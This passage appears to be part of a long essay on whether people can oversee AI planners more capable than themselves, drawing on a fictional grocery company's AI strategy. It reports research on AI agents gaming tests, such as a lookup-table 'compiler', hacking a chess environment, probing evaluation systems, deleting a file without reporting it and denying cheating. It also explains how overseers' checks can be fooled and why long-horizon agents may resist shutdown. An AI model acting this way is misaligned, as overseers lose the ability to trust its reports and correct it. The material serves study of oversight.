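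The study by Wen and colleagues is the best evidence that optimisation can exploit people as well as reward models. When they rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward signal was responsible. But the study only compares models before and after training, so it does not show whether a stronger model would mislead people more. The models were small even for 2024, the evaluators were in a hurry and had no AI help, and the programming reward was designed to imitate hasty checking.

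The researchers also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On these programs, the probe did little better than guessing.

### Stronger models and longer programs

Coding agents now write more code than anyone can read, so developers often depend on automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how misleading those tests can be. An agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. It may revise its program as often as its budget allows. The researchers then run hidden tests that combine the same features, as a real user would. A database program, for instance, might have to join two tables and group the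 result in a single query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that truly meets the specification should pass both sets. The benchmark measures reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates.

The 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Almost every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Models with better scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, had smaller gaps on average, but even the strongest still had some gap.

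The gap between visible and hidden test scores measures more than gaming. If every agent passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden score, so finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is close to finding that they write better software. Zhao and colleagues partly recognise this. They do not regard the most common kind of failure as deliberate: an agent builds each feature separately, and the features do not work together. One database that failed this way passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits were rare. The clearest was a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and looked up their outputs in a table. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones.

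The distinction matters less to an overseer who sees only the visible tests, because the report looks equally good in both cases. The compiler example also shows how selection makes the problem worse. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

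Longer tasks had larger gaps, at least among the worst cases. The gap at the 90th percentile (a level that only one run in ten exceeds) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. This suggests that passing tests is weaker evidence about a large program than about a small one. Each visible test checks only one feature, but interactions between features multiply as programs grow, much as interactions between tools do in Wang and Huang's model. The pattern doesn't prove that agents game long tasks more, because length explained only about a fifth of the variation and longer programs are also harder to write.

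More effort did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse as the search went on. The trend was clearer in an earlier version of the study, on agents that speed up code for graphics chips. Agents were more likely to speed up an isolated piece of code than the full training of a model that used it. The difference between these two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds of revision to 57.8 after 100.

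Improving the visible tests had mixed effects. Adding tests that combine features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but a broader set of tests increased the gap by 25 points on the C compiler task, where the agent struggled to satisfy more demands at once.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

Other tests count cheating directly, including one that the security company Gray Swan started publishing in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

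Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, as InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, so a developer's training methods may matter as much as the strength of its models. Even at a rate of 0.8%, the grocery company's agents would cheat eight times a day if they did a thousand tasks a day.

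Rates are much higher in some tests of hacking skill, where the agent must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for runs in which models broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the evaluation software. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs, and that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

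*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compared the measured and real performance of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the apparent successes were false.

Impossible tasks give the clearest evidence, because a model can succeed only by cheating and nobody has to judge the quality of its work. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. The earlier o1-preview attempted to hack in 36%. Both models are now old. One of AISI's own tasks was accidentally impossible because of a faulty set-up. The model kept trying, and even ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's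 evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

These tests show what a system does when honest work cannot succeed, but not how often it cheats when honest work is merely harder. Still, overseers can easily create a similar situation without noticing, such as when a board asks for an installation in nine months that nobody could finish in less than twelve.

### Why the trends point different ways

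People tend to give stronger systems harder work. On a fixed task, a stronger model may have a smaller gap between its test results and what the tests were meant to check, because it can do the intended work. But if its owner then moves it from 5,000-line programs to 50,000-line ones, the longer task may cancel the improvement. Benchmarks that fix the task don't measure this combined effect, nor do comparisons of long and short tasks that use the same model.

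The cheating rate that a test records also depends on how much of the cheating it catches. Suppose an AI cheats in 20% of its tasks and reviewers catch 95% of those cases. They record a rate of 19% and miss cheating in 1% of tasks. If the AI's successor cheats in 4% of tasks but reviewers catch only half of those cases, the recorded rate falls to 2%, while undetected cheating, which matters most to the overseer, rises from 1% to 2% of tasks.

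Some evidence suggests that discouraging cheating changes its form. When Kouremetis warned models in detail that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Much of the remaining cheating had shifted from searching the web to probing the evaluation's infrastructure, and four models cheated more after a warning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar but longer progression, in which weaker systems exploit surface features such as length, more capable ones produce false reasoning, and the most capable manipulate the judge or alter the tests and logs.

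So far that progression is more of a warning than an established trend. Deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench, and some of the most serious known cases were easy to detect. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the independent evaluator METR, includes only five incidents in which an agent took active steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. No agent in the collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. However, the collection can include only incidents that somebody noticed.

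Overseers cannot rely on asking a system whether it cheated. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably admit to them and called them wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

Cheating rates also change with the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including many that rarely cheated alone. Rejection was not much of a deterrent, as 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. A low cheating rate for one agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide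 to the rate in a large team of the same agents.

### Measuring without the right answer

Each of these experiments needed a more reliable check than the evaluator it studied. Wen and colleagues used answers from unhurried readers, and Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests, but neither check was perfect. In an extra trial, Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and that had passed a respected collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The respected collection contained only valid programs, so it could not reveal this flaw. The hidden tests would also miss any flaw they don't cover.

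Counts of cheating are also limited by what the detection method can catch. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST likewise describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not as a claim about how any model behaves. Kouremetis cites a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one hacking benchmark, while his own study found it in 37.1% of passes. Because one figure is a share of logs and the other a share of passes, the gap between them doesn't measure how many cases NIST missed, but it does show how much a result can depend on the method.

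When no available judge can evaluate a task, researchers have to simulate the oversight problem. They choose a task with a known answer and weaken the overseer, as the three-minute limit weakened the readers. They can then count the overseer's mistakes. But the readers lacked only time, and with another hour many of them could have found the right answer in the passage, whereas directors reading a ten-year strategy have no passage to check it against.

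## Can people judge plans they could not have made?

Part of the capability-gap argument concerns only what an overseer can understand, so it would still apply if overseers had unlimited time and the results of every plan were visible immediately.

1. An overseer can safely approve a plan only if they can foresee its important effects.
2. A planner that is far enough ahead of its overseer uses options and facts that the overseer does not know.
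3. The overseer therefore cannot foresee the important effects of the planner's best plans.
4. Their approval then stops being informative.

Approval is informative if the overseer approves good plans more often than bad ones. Suppose half of the strategies that the grocery company's AI proposes are good. If the directors approve 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, 75% of the strategies they approve are good. If they approve 90% of both, only half of the approved strategies are good, the same share as before the review.

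Writers have defended the argument with examples from chess, cybernetics and the theory of computation. The first premise is the most doubtful, because people sometimes have very good reasons to accept work they could not have done and cannot follow.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than any human's. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, developed this difficulty into a principle on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia. *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves,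 though they could still predict that it would usually win.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. Before each turn, a spectator assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move the spectator thought unlikely suggests that they missed something if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

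So people can know something useful about a planner better than themselves, and Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the opposite view. Vinge's principle concerns prediction, whereas an overseer usually judges a plan the AI has already disclosed. The grocery directors could not have predicted that their AI's plan would include a haulage firm, but they can read about it in the strategy paper.

Unlike the directors, the spectator knows what the player is trying to achieve. According to Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers were justified in believing it was trying to win because they had written the procedure by which it chose moves. If the directors knew as much about their AI, they could take the surprising purchase of the haulage firm as a sign of insight. But if the AI might be aiming for something else, such as a high score for its strategy papers, the surprise suggests only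 that the purchase serves that aim. Developers train language models without writing their reasoning, so they cannot infer a model's aims from its design in the same way. A planner's skill makes it more likely to achieve its own aims, so a board that approves a plan because the planner is skilled is relying on those aims being aligned with its own.

### Options that nobody thought to list

In the Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice cannot imagine everything a top chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Yudkowsky also notes that the agent need not be more intelligent overall, since a less competent system can surprise people if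 it searches among options they handle badly. Conversely, even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

In the strong version, the agent uses facts that people do not know, so they would not recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it. Arbital's example is a person in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but could not tell that a sketch of an air conditioner was a better solution unless someone ran the machine or explained how it worked.

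Those last conditions matter, because a householder sitting in front of a working air conditioner would soon notice the cold air. A trial can replace understanding if it is quick, cheap and reversible. But it reveals only effects that appear during the trial and that someone looks for. Manufacturers filled cooling machines with chlorofluorocarbons for decades before chemists warned, in 1974, that these gases could damage the ozone layer. Nobody could have learned that by sitting in a cooled room, and the engineers who designed the machines had not foreseen it either.

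An overseer who cannot list a planner's options also cannot write a complete list of prohibitions. The grocery board might ban the sale of warehouses below a certain price and forget to ban a hundred-year lease with the same effect. Listing what the AI may do and forbidding everything else would be safer, but the company would then lose every good option the directors had not thought of. Those options may be most of the reason for using a superior planner.

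### As many responses as disturbances

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control in machines and living things, formulated the law of requisite variety. For example, suppose a warehouse can face twelve kinds of trouble and its manager has three possible responses, none of which gives the same result for two different troubles. At most three troubles can then lead to the same result, so the manager will face at least four different results. To get the same good result every time, the manager would need at least twelve responses.

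*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes requisite variety among its four conditions for being in control. The other three are the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and sufficient alignment between the goals of a system's parts. The paper counts slow reactions and limited reach as a lack of variety, as well as a lack of force.

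Ashby's law does not make oversight of a superior planner hopeless, because a board doesn't need a different response for each of the AI's plans. The law assumes that the same response gives different results for different plans, but after a veto the company always carries on as before, so the board can veto any number of bad strategies. It still needs to know when to use the veto, since a board that vetoes everything gets nothing from its AI. The law becomes more relevant after the directors approve a strategy, because a veto then comes too late and each new problem may need its own remedy.

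### A theorem about every possible program

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no checker could tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. For any program and input, someone could write a second program that simulates the first and then does something harmful if, and only if, the first one stops. A perfect checker for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved to be impossible.

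The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot reliably predict AI. He draws on a related result, Rice's theorem, according to which no method can decide for every program whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output.

Both theorems only rule out a checker that gives the right answer for all programs. An overseer can instead use a checker that approves a program if it can prove the program safe, and otherwise rejects it. For example, a company could require its programmers to give every loop a fixed maximum number of repetitions, and ban other ways of repeating steps. Every program that follows this rule eventually stops, and a checker can confirm that a program follows it by reading the code once. The checker will reject some programs that would have stopped, and some useful programs cannot follow the rule, but it never approves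 a program that runs for ever.

Computability theory does not establish how much an overseer would lose by accepting only programs of a checkable kind. The loss would be large if nearly all the plans worth having were of other kinds. The theory also does not provide a definition of harm, which is much harder to write down than a limit on loops.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

The main objection to the comprehension argument is that overseers can often check work they could not have produced. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, summed it up as "evaluation is easier than generation" in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022).

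Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. To find the two primes whose product is 8,633, a person might have to try 24 primes, from 2 up to 89, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes only one multiplication. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. A computer can check them in a split second, but finding them from their product is practically impossible. The check works no matter where the answer came from, so an overseer who has done it can safely accept the factors even from a far more intelligent machine that is trying to deceive them.

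The grocery company faces problems of this kind. Suppose the directors want to close 15 of its 40 warehouses, save at least £20 million a year and keep every town they serve within 50 miles of a remaining warehouse. There are about 40 billion ways to choose the 15, so a suitable set may be very hard to find. But if the costs are known, a clerk can check a proposed set by adding up the savings and measuring the distances.

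In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems that it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. As Leike notes, most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If so, some problems have solutions that are always quick to check but not always quick to find.

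How much easier a plan is to check than to make depends on what the AI claims about it. A clerk with a calculator can check a claim that closing a particular set of warehouses would save £20 million. To check that no other set would save more, the clerk has to rule out the alternatives, and there may be no short way to do that. A board can therefore be sure that a plan meets its requirements without knowing whether a much better one exists.

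Leike extends the principle to sport, consumer products, jobs and academic research. His most precise evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference where separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, compared with the 62.5% expected if each had accepted a random quarter of the papers. They could also agree because they share a bias, but their verdicts do contain some information about the papers, and reviewing takes roughly one per cent of the effort of writing.

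Overseers can also check small parts of a claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, this check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the problem, however persuasively the AI defends the schedule.

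If a schedule breaks 20 of its 200 requirements, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a fault. If it breaks only one, the organiser needs about 600 random checks for the same chance, so checking all 200 requirements would be quicker. Some tasks allow a better test, in which a fault anywhere is likely to show up, though nobody has one for business strategies. Freivalds' check for the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) has at least an even chance of exposing a wrong product in each round, so 20 rounds leave less than one chance in a million of missing it.

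Zhang and colleagues also allow for human error. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also make a reviewer more likely to reject a true claim by mistake. A reviewer who carries out each check correctly 98% of the time has only a 56% chance of completing 29 checks without a mistake. So far, the researchers have tested the method only in simulations with a second language model as the reviewer. The answers this model accepted without revision were more accurate for only some pairs of models.

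### What machine-checked proofs leave for people

The advantage of checking over producing is greatest in formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. Its checker accepts a step only if fixed logical rules allow it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models, because it does not matter if they make things up. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. People need to trust only the checker, which is small.

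In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need five months to read it all. But someone who trusts the Lean checker needs to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on.

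Mathematicians had accepted Fermat's Last Theorem for decades, so they learned little about it from the new proof. The proof is still a clear counterexample to the first premise of the comprehension argument, because people can safely accept Claude's 13 million lines as a proof even though no one could follow all of them.

AI can also prove facts about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers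 of generated inputs. Such testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them up to a set size.

The guarantee for the 123 libraries covers only 239 test entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but they could still produce wrong answers.

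People still have to decide whether the proved statement is the one that matters. Suppose a program is meant to sort a list of suppliers by price. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A careful programmer would also require the output to contain the same suppliers as the input. In terms of Goodhart's law, the specification is a proxy for what people want, and a program can be proved to meet it even when its author left out a requirement.

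Specialists in verification have reached similar conclusions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

The software company Succinct ran into this problem when it used Claude to verify the mathematics of a system called VEIL. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the work exposed a real bug and took at most twice as long as writing the paper about the system. But a mistake in the trusted base, which contains the definitions and assumptions that the checker accepts without proof, had weakened one of the theorems. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, although the weaker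 one would have been easier. The company found most of the problems only after building a tool that helped people audit the work. Claude cooperated here, but an overseer guarding against a system with bad intentions cannot count on that.

### Where checking is not easy enough

Leike names several exceptions to his own principle. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate than honest work. His example is a hidden flaw that a malicious AI could plant in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who had never heard of this trick would not look for it. Reviewers who suspect that code is dangerous cannot simply run it to see what it does, and rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

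John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, goes further and argues that checking is not generally easier than doing. NP is a biased sample of problems because, by definition, it includes only those whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem, where anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops.

An overseer could reply that they don't have to judge arbitrary programs. If they cannot tell whether a program stops, they can ask for a clearer one. This reply, which also answers Alfonseca and colleagues, works as long as the overseer realises that they cannot tell, but misleading work may look perfectly clear. In the study by Wen and colleagues, readers approved more wrong answers after the model had learned to write more consistent arguments.

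*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces much of Wentworth's disagreement with another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, to this question. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate most things, including to AI. Wentworth doubts that checking is easy even for the ordinary goods in his house, which may have flaws a buyer would never notice. Leike uses consumer products to support the opposite view, since comparing smartphones is much easier than building one. But he concedes that low-quality dietary supplements flood the market, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to test them.

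Both can be right, because Leike's principle compares checking with doing, whereas safe approval requires checking to be easy enough for a particular overseer. Finding the flaws in a refrigerator is easier than building a better one, yet most buyers still miss some of them. If a strategy took 10,000 hours of expert work and a sound review takes 100, checking is a hundred times easier than doing, but a board with only ten hours will still do it badly. If the next strategy takes a million hours and its review takes 1,000, checking is a thousand times easier than doing, but the board needs ten times as long as before.

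Overseers may also fail because they do not know what to ask. A comment on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* recalls a scenario in which someone asks an AI to design a fusion power generator. The design might work as promised but also make it easy to build a bomb. A person who never thinks to ask about bombs could check every calculation and approve the design.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

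*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear tests of success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear tests, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot define what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, are mainly worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because they think AI safety research depends on many of them.

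The history of science provides an example. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Asking more physicists at the time would not have helped, because they shared the mistake. Repeated testing often corrects such errors, and it does so faster in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in fields such as psychology.

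*Can we safely automate alignment research*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, divides research in a similar way. Work that aims to raise a number is easy to check, and people have a good record of evaluating normal science. For conceptual work, often the only available test is that "humans think about it", which Carlsmith considers comparatively weak.

In January, *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reported that Leike's team at Anthropic had focused its scalable oversight research on the hardest fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but had made little progress. Leike also described alignment work at the time as "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what models produced. By September, Claude had written a proof too long for anyone to read. That did little harm because the task was crisp and Lean could check the proof. No similar checker exists for an equally long argument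 about what a company should do.

Few real jobs consist only of crisp tasks. A reader who replied to Leike pointed out that an AI makes dozens of fuzzy choices while writing code, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. An overseer may therefore be unable to separate out the fuzzy parts for special attention.

### Which kind of task is a ten-year strategy?

The grocery company's strategy contains both kinds of claim.

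| Claim in the strategy | How the directors can check it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Every town stays within fifty miles of a warehouse | Measure the distances | Crisp |
| The company can repay its loans if sales follow the forecast | Redo the calculation | Crisp |
| The company can leave the port leases after five years | Have lawyers read the contracts | Mostly crisp |
| Trade through the two ports will double by year eight | Pay for a rival forecast, or wait | Fuzzy |
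| Competitors will not respond by cutting prices | Ask experts, or wait | Fuzzy |

Crisp checks are better at rejecting a strategy than at justifying one. A single clause that could bankrupt the company is enough reason to reject the strategy, and the directors can understand the clause once somebody points it out. Approval can't rest on any single fact, because the directors can be certain that the repayments add up and still have no idea whether sales will follow the forecast. Most of the strategy's value depends on the last two rows of the table, so overall it counts as fuzzy.

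Such a plan is also hard to test safely. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct feedback, which can be dangerous, and safer substitutes, which may not track what people care about. Developers who wanted to train an AI to make money could reward it for profits in a simulated market, for profits in a real one, or for raising the value of an actual company. Each test is more direct than the last and riskier. For the grocery company, the equivalents are a computer simulation, a trial at one warehouse and the full strategy. The warehouse trial would show whether customers tolerate longer delivery routes, but not how competitors respond to a company that has closed fifteen warehouses.

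The comprehension argument is therefore weak as a general claim about superior planners but fairly strong for a plan like this one. Even here, the directors lose less by their ignorance if long-range forecasts can't be much better than their own, and planning that far ahead may have diminishing returns.

The board can ask for a plan that is easier to check, as an overseer would if given an unreadable program. It could tell the AI to close the warehouses three at a time, take leases with an exit after two years, and specify in advance what sales figures would show that the strategy is failing. The directors would then approve a series of smaller plans, each with some evidence from the last. But short leases cost more than long ones, and competitors would have time to react. If the original strategy was as good as the AI predicted, the company gives up part of that strategy's value to get a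 plan the board can judge.

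## Planning horizon: long-term plans and delayed results

Even if the directors understood every page of the grocery company's ten-year strategy, they would have to approve it years before its results came in, and those results might be hard to interpret. Suppose a good strategy adds one percentage point a year to the company's growth, while luck typically moves growth up or down by five points. Over n years, the typical error in the average is 5/√n points, so the directors would need about a hundred years of results before the benefit was twice the typical error. A change to the milk-ordering program is much easier to judge. Even if its weekly results at each warehouse were just as noisy, forty warehouses with independent luck would produce a hundred results in less than three weeks. The strategy also yields a single profit figure for many decisions, so the directors couldn't tell from a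 good year whether the closures, the leases or the haulage firm was responsible. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

A long-term plan can also reach a harmful result through steps that look harmless. In the first year, the AI might move the stock records to a system that only it maintains. In the second, it might replace fixed supplier contracts with ones that it renegotiates every hour. In the third, it might advise the company not to replace the planners who retire. Each step would save money, and the directors could understand and defend it. After the third, nobody at the company could run it without the AI.

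### Judging results or judging steps

An overseer can reward an AI for how sound each piece of its work looks on inspection or for what the work achieves. Paul Christiano compared the two in a comment on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022). To give process-based feedback on a program, the overseer reads the code, asks the AI to explain its decisions and evaluates the program without running it. To give outcome-based feedback, the overseer runs the code, monitors the resources it uses and sees what users say in the first hour.

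Process-based feedback wastes information about outcomes. Christiano notes that running an engineer's code is extremely helpful for evaluating it, and that running it matters more as engineers get better, because the overseer is less able to judge their decisions directly. But outcome-based feedback rewards anything that makes the outcome look good. An AI trained this way might learn to write good software, or it might learn to tamper with logs and fake or destroy users' complaints.

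Outcome-based feedback on a ten-year strategy also takes ten years to arrive. The directors could instead reward early signs of success, such as first-year profits, but these are proxies, and selling warehouses raises first-year profits even when it is a bad decision. Judging each step on its merits gives feedback in time to act on it, but that feedback is only as good as the directors' judgement, which a persuasive strategy paper can mislead.

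### The case for not building long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) argue that some long-term planning agents are too dangerous to build. They are especially concerned with agents trained by reinforcement learning that plan far ahead much better than people do. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their power to do so whenever it gets the chance.

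An agent's incentive to prevent its own shutdown grows with its planning horizon. Suppose an agent earns one point a day, and its owners might switch it off tomorrow. If it counts only today's reward, it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown. If it counts the next ten years, it would lose about 3,650 points by being shut down tomorrow. It would then benefit from giving up a month of reward to make the shutdown one percentage point less likely.

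Developers would normally look for such behaviour in tests. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Michael Cohen works, explains that to find out whether a system would escape human control if it could, testers have to give it an opportunity. A test with a real opportunity may cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, but a capable agent may notice that an opportunity is fake, and then it has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are. Cohen and colleagues conclude that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents.

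They therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The article's abstract also mentions mandatory reporting.

The argument is convincing for an agent that maximises its long-run reward, but it is less clear that training produces such agents. A system shaped by reinforcement learning may have habits that usually earn reward without aiming for reward. The proposal also needs a definition of "sufficiently capable" that regulators can apply before anyone builds the agent. A ban would also give up any benefits of long-term planners, although these may be small.

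### Barak and Edelman's case against superhuman strategy

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expected AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields. They accepted for the sake of argument that someone might build an AI with long-term goals, but they doubted that it would dominate. They thought the important contest was between long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI. A short-term system produces something people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a program that meets set requirements. A long-term system pursues an aim such as maximising a company's value over the next decade. People would lose control only if long-term systems were so much more useful that anyone who refused to use them would fall far behind. Barak and Edelman gave six reasons to doubt that long-term systems would have such an advantage.

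1. Skill at processing information has diminishing returns over longer horizons, because complex systems become unpredictable.
2. Developers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system and use those instead.
3. An AI's performance may be limited by its data and computing power, so it could not improve without limit by rewriting its own code.
4. The signal from reinforcement learning may weaken exponentially as the horizon grows.
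5. Developers will therefore build powerful systems by training them on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word.
6. Such training will consistently produce a particular long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with the short-term objective or causally related to it.

The first claim is the most important, and its main example is weather forecasting. Sophisticated models predict tomorrow's weather much better than simple rules do, but their advantage shrinks as they forecast further ahead, until nobody can beat the seasonal average. More skill extends the useful range only slowly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the range by only about twenty days.

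The fourth claim also rests on simple arithmetic. If an AI receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, it will reach the reward in 60% of attempts at a ten-step task but only 0.6% of attempts at a hundred-step task. Christiano agreed that this makes complex long-term skills harder to train, but pointed out that models trained only to predict the next word had already learned a good deal about how events unfold over longer periods. He expected that developers could quickly adapt such models to pursue long-term goals. He was also sceptical of the second claim, because nobody had a convincing example of extracting a short-term module from a long-term system.

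### An AI adviser or an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman illustrate their argument with two ways a company might use AI. In the first, AI advisers simulate the effects of decisions and make suggestions, but people decide. An adviser has to explain how its suggestion would improve some measure that people understand. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share.

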